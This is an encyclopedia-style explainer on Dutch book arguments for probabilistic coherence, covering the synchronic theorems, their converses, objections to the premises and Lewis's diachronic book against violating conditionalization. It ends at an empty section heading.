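# Dutch book arguments for probabilistic coherence

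## How credences that break the probability axioms lead to a sure loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by a person's own degrees of belief, that together lose that person money whatever happens. The name comes from bookmakers, who, Lehman reported in *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955), call a book "dutch" when it is bound to lose. Frank Ramsey, in Cambridge in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, in Italy a year or two later, independently connected such bets with the laws of probability. Their idea grew into a standard argument for probabilism, the view that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the probability axioms. Philosophers have since extended the argument to how beliefs should change over time.

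Suppose someone believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.5 that it will not. For this person, $0.60 is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and $0.50 is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it does not. The two bets together cost $1.10. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so someone who buys both loses $0.10 whether or not it rains.

### Bets, prices and axioms

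A credence is a number, normally between 0 and 1, that represents a person's degree of belief in a proposition. A bet on a proposition A with stake S pays S if A is true and nothing otherwise. A person's betting quotient q for A is the price in dollars at which they would either buy or sell the bet when the stake is $1. For any other stake S, the price is qS. The buyer therefore gains S − qS if A is true and loses qS if A is false. Selling a bet is equivalent to buying it with a negative stake.

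Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, uses an imaginary bet to show why it matters that the bettor may have to either buy or sell. A psychologist, Ms A, asks Mr B to name his quotient and only afterwards picks the stake, positive or negative. If Mr B knew he would be the buyer, he would quote low, and if he knew he would be the seller, he would quote high. Since he doesn't know which he will be, he does best to quote what he really thinks. De Finetti ran this kind of exercise with his students on Italian football matches. He also invited the porter, who nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

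Dutch book arguments assume that a person's credence in a proposition equals their betting quotient for it. This assumption can be disputed, but the mathematical result depends only on the quotients.

The expected value of a bet is the sum of its possible gains and losses, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that outcome. If an agent with credence q in a proposition pays $q for a bet that returns $1 if the proposition is true, the expected value is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)(−q), which is zero. Each bet in a Dutch book is fair in this sense, even though the bets together guarantee a loss.

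The axioms are:

1. Range: every credence lies between 0 and 1.
2. Certainty: a tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has credence 1.
3. Finite additivity: if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* has a weaker first axiom, that no credence is negative. Together with the other two axioms, this still rules out credences above 1. Since A and not-A are incompatible and "A or not-A" is a tautology, those two axioms make the credences in A and not-A sum to 1. If neither credence is negative, neither can exceed 1.

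### A book against each violation

According to the Dutch book theorem, if a set of betting quotients violates the probability axioms, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. The proof takes the axioms one at a time and lists the bets that guarantee a loss when each is violated.

If an agent's quotient for A is above 1, say 1.2, the agent will pay $1.20 for a bet that returns at most $1, losing $0.20 if A is true and $1.20 if A is false. If the quotient is negative, say −0.1, the agent will "sell" the bet for −$0.10, which means paying someone $0.10 to take it. The agent then loses $0.10 if A is false and $1.10 if A is true.

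Suppose the agent violates the certainty axiom by having a quotient of 0.9 for a tautology. The agent will sell a bet on the tautology for $0.90, but must then pay out $1, and so loses $0.10. A quotient above 1 leads to the loss already described.

A bookie needs three bets to guarantee a loss for an agent whose credences violate additivity. Suppose A and B are incompatible, and the agent's prices are 0.3 for a bet on A, 0.4 for a bet on B and 0.6 for a bet on "A or B". The bookie sells the agent the bets on A and on B, and buys the bet on "A or B" from the agent.

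| What happens | Bet on A, bought for $0.30 | Bet on B, bought for $0.40 | Bet on "A or B", sold for $0.60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | +$0.70 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| B is true | −$0.30 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| Neither is true | −$0.30 | −$0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.10 |

Bets on A and on B together have exactly the same payoffs as a bet on "A or B", so the agent must pay out whatever the two bets win on the one sold, and loses the difference in price. If the price of the disjunction is too high instead of too low, the bookie reverses every bet. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, describes a bookmaker trading contracts on a horse race that each pay a pound of gold. The bookmaker values the contract on Stewball at one ounce, the contract on Molly at one ounce, and the contract on either horse winning at four. A customer can buy the two separate contracts for two ounces, sell the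 combined one back for four, and repeat this for as long as the bookmaker keeps trading.

Gillies proves a multiplication law by the same method. It uses a conditional bet, one that both sides call off, with all money returned, if some condition E turns out false. Let the agent's quotient be 0.5 for E, 0.6 for A on condition that E, and 0.2 for "A and E". The law demands 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for "A and E", so the agent has priced it too low. The bookie has the agent sell a $1 bet on "A and E" for $0.20, buy a $1 conditional bet on A for $0.60, and buy a bet on E with a stake of $0.60 for $0.30. If E is false, the conditional bet is off and the agent has taken in $0.20 and spent $0.30. If E is true, the stake won on E pays for the conditional bet, and the payoffs on A cancel. Either way the agent is down $0.10. (All these prices are prices at one time. What the agent should believe after learning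 E is a further matter.)

### The geometric proof

The axiom-by-axiom proof has a gap because people do not have credences in everything, and someone with missing credences can face a sure loss without directly violating any of the three axioms. Suppose a person has credence 0.3 in A and 0.5 in "A and B", and has never considered "A and not B". Additivity does not apply to these two numbers alone. Yet the person will sell the bet on A for $0.30 and buy the bet on "A and B" for $0.50, losing at least $0.20 in every case.

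The blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* credits de Finetti with a proof that covers every finite list of propositions. For each way the world could be, the proof uses a row with 1 for every true proposition and 0 for every false one. For the list A, B, "A or B", with A and B incompatible, the possible rows are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The agent's credences also form a row, here (0.3, 0.4, 0.6), and each row is a point in space.

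Credences satisfy the axioms exactly when their point is a weighted average of the truth-value points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The weights are the probabilities of the cases, and the credence in a proposition is the total weight of the cases in which it is true. In the example, the weighted averages fill a flat triangle where the third coordinate equals the sum of the other two. The point (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) lies just off this triangle.

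Let the agent's credences be any point c outside the region of weighted averages, and let c* be the point of the region nearest to c. All the truth-value points lie either on the plane through c* perpendicular to the line from c* to c, or on the far side of that plane from c. If one of them lay on the near side, a small step from c* towards it would stay within the region and come closer to c, so c* would not be the nearest point. The plane therefore separates c from every truth-value point.

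The stakes are the coordinates of c − c*. If the agent buys bets with these stakes, the total gain in a case w is the sum, over all propositions, of stake times (truth value minus credence), or (c − c*) · (w − c). Since w lies on or beyond the plane, this gain is at most minus the squared distance from c to c*, so it is negative in every case. For (0.3, 0.4, 0.6), the nearest point is about (0.267, 0.367, 0.633), and the difference is one thirtieth of (1, 1, −1). Multiplying these stakes by 30 gives (1, 1, −1), so the agent buys the bets on A and B and sells the bet on "A or B". This is the book in the table, with the same loss of $0.10.

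### What Ramsey and de Finetti did

Ramsey wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926, but it was not published until 1931, after his death. De Finetti had written out his theory by April 1928 and published first, in 1930. According to Gillies, neither man influenced the other, because Ramsey died without knowing of de Finetti's work and de Finetti probably read Ramsey's paper only after 1937, by which time his own theory was complete.

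Ramsey and de Finetti are now jointly credited with the Dutch book theorem, but they argued differently. Ramsey had doubts about measuring belief with money bets, so he began from preferences between gambles. He looked for a proposition whose truth matters to the agent only through the prizes attached to it. If the agent also doesn't care which of two unequal prizes depends on its truth and which on its falsity, the agent's credence in it must be one half. Ramsey used such a proposition to measure how much the agent values different outcomes, and then used those values to measure other credences. If the agent is indifferent between an outcome worth x for certain and a gamble worth y if p is true and z if it is not, the credence in p is (x − z)/(y − z). By the same rule, the credence in not-p is (x − y)/(z − y), and the two sum to 1. Ramsey thus derived the probability laws from axioms about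 preference. He mentions the Dutch book only in a remark that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone who broke these laws, and that the victim would "stand to lose in any event". Skyrms regards the bettor as a dramatic device in Ramsey's argument, which shows some deeper fault in the agent.

De Finetti (1937) based his account of probability on betting. *La prévision* identifies a person's probability for an event with their betting quotient, calls a set of quotients coherent if no opponent could choose stakes that guarantee a win, and derives the laws of probability from that condition alone. De Finetti measured the stakes in money, provided they were small for the person betting. He later moved closer to Ramsey on this point, and in one of his last papers he gave up betting as the basis altogether.

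### The converse theorem

Showing that incoherent credences allow a Dutch book does not show that obeying the axioms protects against one. If people who obeyed the axioms were also open to sure losses, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to obey them, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Alan Hájek. The argument for probabilism therefore also needs the converse theorem, which states that if a set of betting quotients satisfies the axioms, no set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss.

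Kemeny (1955), in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, and Lehman proved this independently in the same year. Critics had faulted Rudolf Carnap for simply assuming, in his theory of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, that degrees of confirmation obey the probability axioms. Kemeny answered them by showing that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient for degrees of confirmation to serve as fair betting quotients.

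The proof uses expected value. If the agent's credences satisfy the axioms, each credence is a weighted average of the proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) across the possible cases, with the same weights for every proposition. For any finite set of bets at the agent's prices, we can use these weights to average the agent's total gain over the cases. Each bet contributes its stake times the difference between the proposition's average truth value and the agent's credence in it. That difference is zero, so the average total gain is also zero. The gains therefore cannot all be negative, so in at least one case the agent does not lose.

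For example, an agent whose earlier prices are corrected to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 might buy the bet on A and sell the bet on B. The agent then gains $1.10 if A is true, loses $0.90 if B is true and gains $0.10 if neither is. Weighting these outcomes by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gives an average of 0.33 − 0.36 + 0.03 = 0. The average is zero whatever stakes the bookie chooses, so the agent breaks even or better in at least one outcome.

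### Which losses and which bets count

Both theorems depend on the list of cases over which a loss has to be sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "if b has F, then something has F". This is a truth of logic but not a propositional tautology, so an agent could satisfy the certainty axiom, as stated for tautologies, and still bet against it and be sure to lose. Requiring credence 1 in all logical truths leaves the same problem for "nothing is both red and green all over", which is necessary but not a truth of logic. Even if the axiom covers every necessary truth, someone who gives credence 0.9 to a fact that everyone at the table already knows will lose on it. The remedy is to use the same list of possible cases to define both what counts as certain in the axiom and what counts as a sure loss. The geometric proof does this automatically, because it uses the same rows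 for both. A longer list makes the axiom weaker, which can allow for doubts about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved.

A stronger condition also rules out any set of bets on which the agent could lose money but could never win any. Suppose an agent has credence 0 in a proposition A that could be true. The agent will sell a $1 bet on A for nothing, then pay $1 if A is true and gain nothing if A is false. This is not a Dutch book, since the loss is not certain, but it violates the stronger condition, which Abner Shimony proposed in 1955. Hacking notes in *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) that Shimony called this condition "coherence" and Kemeny called it "strict fairness"; it is now usually called strict coherence.

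Kemeny showed that exactly one further axiom is needed to rule out books that can lose but never win, namely that no possible proposition gets credence 0. He described this axiom as "highly controversial". The example just given shows why it is necessary. The averaging proof shows that it is sufficient, because if every case has a positive weight, gains that are never positive and sometimes negative cannot average to zero. If some case has weight 0, a loss in that case alone does not change the average. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* overlooks this when it states the converse theorem for books that can lose but never win. The converse holds for all credences that obey the three axioms only if a book has to lose in every case to count.

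Strict coherence is an attractive condition for a horse race, but nobody can meet it when the possibilities are uncountable, meaning that there are too many to list as first, second, third and so on. Suppose a spinner may stop at any point of a circle. At most ten points can have a credence of 0.1 or more, since with eleven the total would exceed 1. In general, at most n points can have a credence of 1/n or more. Every positive credence is at least 1/n for some n, so one could list all the points with positive credence by going through these finite groups in turn. The circle has too many points to list, so nearly all of them must get credence 0, although the spinner could stop at any one. As long as credences are ordinary real numbers, then, everyone who considers such a spinner violates the ban on books that can lose but never win, and it is hard to treat that as a mark of irrationality.

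Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many bets in a book. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for every natural number, exactly one ticket will win, and an agent thinks no ticket is likelier than any other. If the agent gave every ticket the same positive credence, however small, the credences for some finite set of tickets would add up to more than 1, and a finite Dutch book would follow. At one in a million each, for example, the credences for the first two million tickets would add up to 2. So the agent gives each ticket credence 0 and gives "some ticket wins" credence 1. These credences satisfy all three axioms, and no finite book guarantees a loss, because the winner may be a ticket on which nobody has bet.

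An agent who has credence 0 in each ticket of an infinite lottery faces a sure loss if infinitely many bets are allowed. The agent will sell a $1 bet on each ticket for nothing, and because one ticket wins, the agent is certain to pay $1. To rule this out, credences must satisfy countable additivity. This axiom requires the credence that one of an infinite sequence of incompatible propositions is true to equal the sum of the credences in the individual propositions. In the lottery, that sum is 0, but the credence that some ticket wins is 1.

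De Finetti refused to count such a book. He held that people bet on only finitely many things, and that mathematicians had adopted countable additivity because it was convenient, without justifying it from what probability means. Andrei Kolmogorov, whose 1933 axioms are the standard ones, had conceded that he adopted the principle "arbitrarily" and because it had proved useful. De Finetti also disliked that, in the lottery, the principle forces the agent to be at least 99 per cent sure that the winner is in some particular finite set of tickets, when nothing about the lottery favours those tickets over the rest.

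Gillies points out that these two arguments are in tension, because if only finite sets of bets matter, an even spread over all the natural numbers should not matter much either. He sides with Jon Williamson, who in 1999 described a case where an infinite list of betting quotients looks reasonable. A sealed parcel contains a computer print-out of some positive integer, and the agent has to give a betting quotient for each integer. There must be a practical upper limit, but it is hard to say where, so an infinite list is easier to give than one with an arbitrary end. An uneven spread is also natural here, because small numbers are more likely than enormous ones. Once infinite books are allowed, Williamson needs only one more condition, that a finite amount of money changes hands, and de Finetti's own method then yields countable additivity. The book against the lottery agent meets this condition,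 because only one dollar changes hands.

The parcel shows that someone may sensibly quote infinitely many prices. It gives less support to the claim that an even spread is a mistake in a case like the lottery, where we stipulate that no ticket is favoured. Colin Howson, in *De Finetti, Countable Additivity, Consistency and Coherence* (2008), attributes de Finetti's refusal to accept countable additivity more to a view about logic than to the practicalities of betting. De Finetti took coherence to be a consistency constraint, and he thought countable additivity went beyond what such a constraint could include. On that reading, a sure loss from an infinite book cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether such a book reveals any inconsistency.

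## From a sure loss to irrationality: the premises and the objections

The Dutch book theorem and its converse are results about prices, while probabilism is a claim about what it is rational to believe. Getting from one to the other takes three more premises, and philosophers have disputed all three:

1. Fair prices: a person's betting quotient for a proposition should equal their credence in it.
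2. Package principle: the value of a set of bets to a person is the sum of the values of the bets taken singly.
3. Defect: anyone whose fair prices allow a Dutch book is irrational.

Together with the theorem, these premises imply that credences violating the probability axioms are irrational. In a handbook chapter also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, Alan Hájek (2009) takes this standard of rationality to be an ideal, suited to reasoners who know every logical truth.

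### Risk, trifles and utility

An extra dollar usually matters less to people the more money they have, and this alone can make their betting prices differ from their credences. Suppose someone has $100, values money by the square root of their total wealth, and has credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads. A bookie offers a bet that pays $100 on heads. At a price of $43.75, the person ends up with $156.25 on heads and $56.25 on tails. The square roots of these sums are 12.5 and 7.5, which average 10, the square root of the $100 the person already has. So $43.75 is the most they will pay, and the same goes for a bet on tails. Reading credences off these prices gives 0.4375 for each side, a total of 0.875, even though the person's actual credences are coherent.

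This aversion to risk fades as the stakes shrink. For a $1 bet, the same person would pay within a tenth of a cent of $0.50, which is why de Finetti wanted the stakes small. But Ramsey had already noticed a "reluctance to bother with trifles", which can make people turn down tiny bets at any price. Susan Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, allows that a middle range of stakes may avoid both problems, but a bookie could then inflict the sure loss only within that range.

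The standard remedy is to pay the bets in units of utility, which measure how much the agent values an outcome, so that the hundredth unit matters as much as the first. Hájek objects that such units are usually defined by Ramsey's method, which starts from axioms about preference and derives the probability laws along the way. Someone who relies on that method already has an argument for probabilism and hardly needs a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt (1993) replies that the two arguments support each other. Ramsey's method yields a probability function, but the mathematics doesn't show that this function measures belief, and the example of betting makes it plausible that it does.

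### Hedden's objection

Even someone who values only money, and values every dollar equally, may have reason not to bet at their credences. In *Incoherence without Exploitability* (2013), Brian Hedden argues that people should choose whatever maximizes expected utility, including when they choose bets, whether or not their credences obey the axioms. Pettigrew's *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) sets out the objection and answers it.

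For the person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, $0.60 is a fair price for the bet on rain only if the dry case gets a weight of 0.4 instead of the person's actual credence of 0.5. With the actual credences, buying the bet at price x has an expected value of 0.6(1 − x) − 0.5x, or 0.6 − 1.1x, so it is worth buying only if x is no more than 0.6/1.1, about $0.545. The limit for the bet on no rain is 0.5/1.1, about $0.455. The two limits sum to exactly $1, so the person never pays more than $1 for a pair of bets that is certain to return $1.

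Pettigrew has two responses. One is to let people with incoherent credences follow either rule. The person above is then permitted, but not required, to pay $1.10 for the two bets. Pettigrew counts credences as irrational if they permit a choice that is sure to turn out worse than an available alternative. To support letting people follow either rule, he imagines Dima and Esther, who both have credence 0 that it will stay dry, while Dima has credence 0.01 in rain and Esther has 0.99. Because both give the dry case no weight, maximizing expected utility would have each of them pay anything up to £100 for a bet that pays £100 if it rains. Surely Dima may refuse to pay £99. Another of Pettigrew's cases favours Hedden. Someone with credence 0.99 in both a proposition and its negation would be foolish to pay £98 for a bet that pays £100 if the proposition is true, and maximizing expected utility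 caps the price at £50.

Maximizing expected utility may not give an incoherent person a single answer. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but has credence 0.2 in each of "rain with wind" and "rain without wind", and 0.3 in each of the two dry cases. They must pay £4 for a bet that pays £10 if they win, and can bet either on rain or against it. The bet on rain has the higher expected utility if they calculate over two cases, rain and no rain, but the bet against rain has the higher expected utility if they calculate over all four. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to say that maximizing expected utility makes a choice permissible but not required. Hedden concludes instead that the credences are irrational, which is part of what probabilists wanted the Dutch book argument to show.

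Pettigrew's other response is that incoherent credences can lead to bad choices without a Dutch book. Accepting a Dutch book is bad because refusing it would have been better in every case, and a person with incoherent credences can make other choices with the same fault, even when maximizing expected utility. Suppose the person with credences 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain can take either $1.05 for certain or a prize of $1.00 if it rains and $0.99 if it doesn't. If the person has credence 1 in tautologies, the certain sum has an expected value of $1.05. The prize has an expected value of 0.6 × $1.00 + 0.5 × $0.99 = $1.095, so the person takes the prize, even though it is worth less than $1.05 whether or not it rains.

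Pettigrew proves that expected utility never favours such a choice exactly when the credences are a probability function multiplied throughout by some positive number no greater than 1. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out having, say, credence 0.9 in every tautology and 0 in every contradiction. For people with such credences, he relies on the intuition about Dima, that when someone has no credence in the negation, their price should match their credence. They will then accept $0.90 for a bet that must pay out $1. This last step is only as strong as the intuition, but the theorem establishes the rest of probabilism without assuming that people bet at their credences.

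### Separate prices for buying and selling

The fair-prices premise also assumes that people would buy and sell a bet at the same price. But the cautious bettor with $100 would pay at most $43.75 for the bet on heads and sell it for no less than $56.25, because selling at that price leaves them with the same two possible sums as buying at $43.75, with heads and tails swapped. People may also want a gap between their buying and selling prices because they have little evidence. The statistician Cedric Smith developed a theory of such prices in 1961, and Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) covers it at length.

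A person's lower price for A is the highest price at which they will buy a $1 bet on A, and their upper price is the lowest at which they will sell one. Selling a bet on A for $0.70 has the same results as buying a bet on not-A for $0.30, so the upper price for A is $1 minus the lower price for not-A.

Suppose someone has a lower and an upper price for each proposition. A bookie can guarantee them a loss only if no probability function gives every proposition a value from its lower price to its upper price. If some function does, every bet the person accepts has an expected value of at least zero by that function, and the proof of the converse theorem still works. If no function does, we can adapt the geometric proof. A single set of credences was a point, but the person's prices now fill a box, which does not touch the region of weighted averages. A plane separates the box from that region,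 and its direction gives the stakes of a book in which the person buys at lower prices and sells at upper ones.

Someone can therefore have lower prices of 0.3 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, which sum to 0.7, without risking a sure loss. Lower prices of 0.6 and 0.5 do allow a Dutch book. But if 0.6 and 0.5 are the upper prices, a person who sells both bets takes in $1.10 and pays out $1. Without the assumption of a single price, the threat of a sure loss shows that some probability function must fit between a person's lower and upper prices, but it gives no reason to think that the person's opinion should be one such function.

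Walley also uses "coherence" for a stronger condition, under which each price must reflect what the person's other prices already commit them to. Suppose A and B are incompatible, and someone's lower prices are 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for "A or B", with upper prices of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 fall within these ranges, so there is no sure loss. But this person will buy the bets on A and B for $0.70 in total, and together those bets pay the same as a bet on "A or B", so 0.5 understates what they will give for that bet. Raising that price to 0.7 makes the prices coherent in Walley's sense.

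Adam Elga objects in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that separate prices let people turn down a sure gain. One bet loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. A second bet, offered immediately after the first, wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Each bet amounts to paying $10 for a chance of $25, a price of 0.4 per dollar, so someone whose lower prices for H and for not-H are both 0.2 may decline both. Together the bets pay $5 for certain. Declining both is a dominated strategy, meaning that it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Someone with a single credence in H would never decline both, because either H or not-H would have a credence of at least 0.5, which is above the price of 0.4.

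One reply is that a person who knows they will be offered both bets should choose between whole plans. Accepting both bets beats declining both, so the person rules out declining both and takes the second bet if they turned down the first. Elga answers that once the person has turned down the first bet, the second has the same payoffs as it would if offered alone, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

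In either case the person only misses a gain, so Elga's example is not a Dutch book. Anyone who uses it against separate prices has to argue that missing a certain gain is as irrational as accepting a certain loss.

### Do the values of bets add up?

Most Dutch books contain more than one bet, so they depend on the package principle. Vineberg gives the case of a traveller with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. The traveller might risk $2 on either of two bets for a chance to buy a magazine, but would refuse to make both because losing both would mean walking home.

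Frederic Schick turned this kind of doubt into a general objection in *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986). The agent in the earlier example has prices of 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for "A or B". The book works only if the agent pays $0.70 for the first two bets together. But an agent who rejects the package principle can value each bet singly at those prices and still value the pair at $0.60, the same as the bet on "A or B", which has identical payoffs. This agent refuses the book while still valuing equivalent things equally.

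Armendt replies that the traveller's dollars leave out the walk, which the traveller also cares about. Once the payoffs include everything of value, the most likely remaining reason to price a pair of bets below the sum of their separate prices is a special dislike of losses that pile up. But someone with that dislike should also object to doubling the stake on a single bet, and the argument has already assumed that a person's betting quotient doesn't change with the stake. Armendt admits that this leaves the opposite case, in which a pair is worth more than its parts, as when someone overpays for one broad insurance policy compared with two narrow ones. He thinks such cases are too uncommon to spoil the argument as an illustration of how belief guides action. His reply answers the familiar reasons for rejecting the package principle, but it doesn't prove the principle.

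Hájek points out that placing one bet can change a person's confidence in the proposition behind another, whatever the size of the possible losses. In his example, a man is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so betting on Labour lowers his confidence that she is in a good mood. We can't simply exclude such cases, because then no Dutch book could be made against someone whose only incoherent credences concerned propositions like these.

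The principle is weakest for infinite sets of bets, like the book in the infinite lottery. Hájek cites a story by Frank Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can eat any finite number of them without penalty, but she will be expelled from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth eating whatever she does with the others, but she ends up much worse off if she eats them all.

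### Is it irrational to be open to a sure loss?

A person with incoherent credences can avoid any loss by refusing to bet, and may never meet a bookie. Hájek compares the mere possibility of a sure loss to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice. Only people who go to Venice face that possibility, but it is hardly a reason to stay away.

Some defenders start from a game in which people must post prices and an opponent then chooses the bets. If the opponent plays to win, posting incoherent prices is imprudent. But Vineberg, drawing on earlier critics, argues that this constrains only the prices people should post and leaves open what they should believe. Suppose someone must price a claim they know is either logically true or logically false, but they don't know which. A price of 0.5 guarantees a loss against a skilful opponent, while 0 or 1 might be right, so it can be prudent to post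 an extreme price even when the evidence supports an intermediate credence.

Hájek's "Czech book" objection is that incoherence also makes sure gains possible. The person with credences 0.6 and 0.5 loses $0.10 by buying both bets, but gains $0.10 by selling both. If being open to a sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, being open to a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to violate them. Hájek repairs the argument by considering bets that are fair or favourable, since anyone who will pay $0.50 for a bet will gladly pay $0.40. With such bets, only incoherent agents face sure losses, but everyone can make sure gains. For example, someone with credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain can buy both bets for $0.40 each and make $0.20. Incoherent agents therefore have a special weakness and no matching advantage, though a person who expects to meet only generous bookies still has no practical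 reason to worry about it.

### Readings on which the book reveals an inconsistency

Many defenders agree that the danger of losing money can't be the point. Skyrms finds a deeper fault identified in Ramsey's argument, which is that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how the options are described. Ramsey called this "absurd". Armendt calls it divided-mind inconsistency, which means giving "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing". A person who refuses to bet still has this fault, and a Czech book exposes it just as well.

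This reading fits violations of additivity, provided that the package principle holds, but it fits violations of the certainty axiom less easily. Armendt argues that a bet paying $1 if a tautology is true is a gift of $1, so anyone who prices it lower is valuing one thing in two ways. Vineberg counters with the example of someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard of its proof. This person has missed a logical fact, but needn't have two opinions about the same thing.

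Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that this reading misplaces the fault. Someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" would be making a mistake even if they had no preferences.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach tried to locate the inconsistency in what people believe about bets. On their account, someone with credence q in a claim regards q as the fair betting quotient, so someone with incoherent credences regards a set of bets as fair even though they cannot all be fair. Vineberg replies that a person can have a credence without the concept of a fair bet. Someone who knows that a claim is either logically true or logically false may also have credence 0.5 in it while knowing that 0.5 is not a fair quotient. Patrick Maher (1997) argues that Howson and Urbach's attempt to explain fairness without using preference or utility fails.

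Christensen proposes that credences "sanction" bets as fair, meaning that they justify judging the bets fair, other things being equal. Maher objected that if other things are not equal, the fault in a set of bets may not lie in the beliefs. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), Christensen therefore considers "simple agents", who value only money, and every dollar equally. A simple agent's credences justify bets at the matching odds with no further conditions. If those odds, offered together, guarantee a loss, they are defective, and Christensen infers that the credences are too. Since this defect does not seem to come from the agent's unusual preferences, he concludes that the same credences are defective in anyone.

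Maher also argued that Christensen needs a further premise, that if credences sanction each of two bets, they sanction both together. Maher said this premise can't be defended by assuming additivity. Christensen answers that one bet can't change the value of another for a simple agent, so if the odds don't fit together, the beliefs that justify them don't either. He thinks people would accept this even without a view on whether probabilities add. That is plausible, but someone who accepts Schick's objection could reasonably ask for a stronger argument.

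Vineberg thinks preferences remain essential to the argument. Beliefs justify bets only in combination with what a person wants, so the simple agent's trouble shows a fault in the combination. The same beliefs might do no harm alongside other wants. Christensen would say that the preferences only help to diagnose a fault already in the beliefs. But every such diagnosis involves both beliefs and preferences, so it can't by itself show which is at fault. Christensen concedes that his argument is far from conclusive.

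Anna Mahtani (2021), in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, attacks all these readings by asking what makes a loss "guaranteed". If a guaranteed loss is one that occurs in every metaphysically possible world, then anyone who doubts that George Orwell was Eric Blair can be Dutch-booked, because the two names refer to the same man in every such world. If it is one that occurs in every world where the agent has their actual credences, then anyone unsure of their own credences can be Dutch-booked. For example, someone whose credence in P is 0.5, but who is only 0.9 confident of this, will sell for $0.90 a bet that pays $1 if their credence in P is 0.5, and so lose $0.10 in every such world.

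The theorem holds on each of these meanings, as long as the axioms use the same list of cases, but Mahtani argues that this doesn't settle which list matters for rationality. If we choose the list on which only people we already think irrational face a sure loss, we beg the question against anyone who disagrees. A defender can answer that finite additivity holds on every list, and that the lists differ only in which propositions count as certain or incompatible. But the defender still needs an independent reason to care more about losses across one list than another.

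James Joyce's accuracy argument (1998) doesn't use bets. Joyce measures how far credences are from the truth values and shows that for any credences that violate the axioms, some alternative credences are closer to the truth in every case. With squared distance as the measure, the nearest point c* in the geometric proof is such an alternative, though Mahtani's question about which cases to count arises here too.

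## Dutch books over time: conditionalization and Reflection

The probability axioms constrain a person's credences at any one time. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that they leave open how those credences should change. Someone can obey the axioms on Monday, learn something overnight, and obey them again on Tuesday with completely different credences.

The usual rule for learning is conditionalization: a person who learns exactly E adopts their earlier credence in A given E as their new credence in A. Their credence in A given E is their betting quotient for A in a bet that both sides call off if E is false. By the multiplication law, it equals their credence in "A and E" divided by their credence in E, as long as their credence in E is above 0. Someone with credence 0.5 in E and 0.3 in "A and E" therefore has credence 0.6 in A given E. If they conditionalize after learning exactly E, their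 new credence in A is 0.6.

The price of the conditional bet doesn't establish this rule, because the person sets it before learning whether E is true.

### Lewis's strategy

David Lewis showed how to make a Dutch book against someone who plans to violate conditionalization. Paul Teller published the argument in 1973 and credited Lewis, whose own account appeared in 1999. Because the bets come at different times, philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book, or a Dutch strategy.

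Suppose the agent has the credences above but plans to have credence 0.4 in A after learning E. Before anyone knows whether E is true, the bookie sells the agent three bets, each at the agent's own price:

- $0.30 for a bet that pays $1 if A and E are both true
- $0.30 for a bet that pays $0.60 if E is false
- $0.10 for a bet that pays $0.20 if E is true

If E turns out to be true, the agent sells the bookie a $1 bet on A for $0.40, a fair price by the agent's new credence.

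| What happens | Cost of the three bets | Winnings on them | Received for the bet on A | Paid out on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and A are true | −$0.70 | +$1.20 | +$0.40 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 |
| E is true, A is false | −$0.70 | +$0.20 | +$0.40 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| E is false | −$0.70 | +$0.60 | no bet | no bet | −$0.10 |

Together, the $0.30 bets amount to a conditional bet on A, bought for $0.60. If E is true, the agent in effect sells it back for $0.40 and loses $0.20. With the $0.10 bet included, the agent loses $0.10 whether or not E is true. In general, this guaranteed loss is the credence in E times the gap between the conditional credence and the planned one. If the planned credence is too high instead of too low, the bookie reverses every bet.

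Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that nobody can make such a book against an agent who obeys the axioms and plans to conditionalize. The averaging proof from the basic theorem still works. Any bet the agent makes after learning E has an average gain of zero when weighted by the agent's credences conditional on E. If we then weight these averages by the agent's original credences in what they might learn, the later bets still average zero. The earlier bets also average zero by the original credences, so the total can't be negative in every case.

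### What the strategy needs

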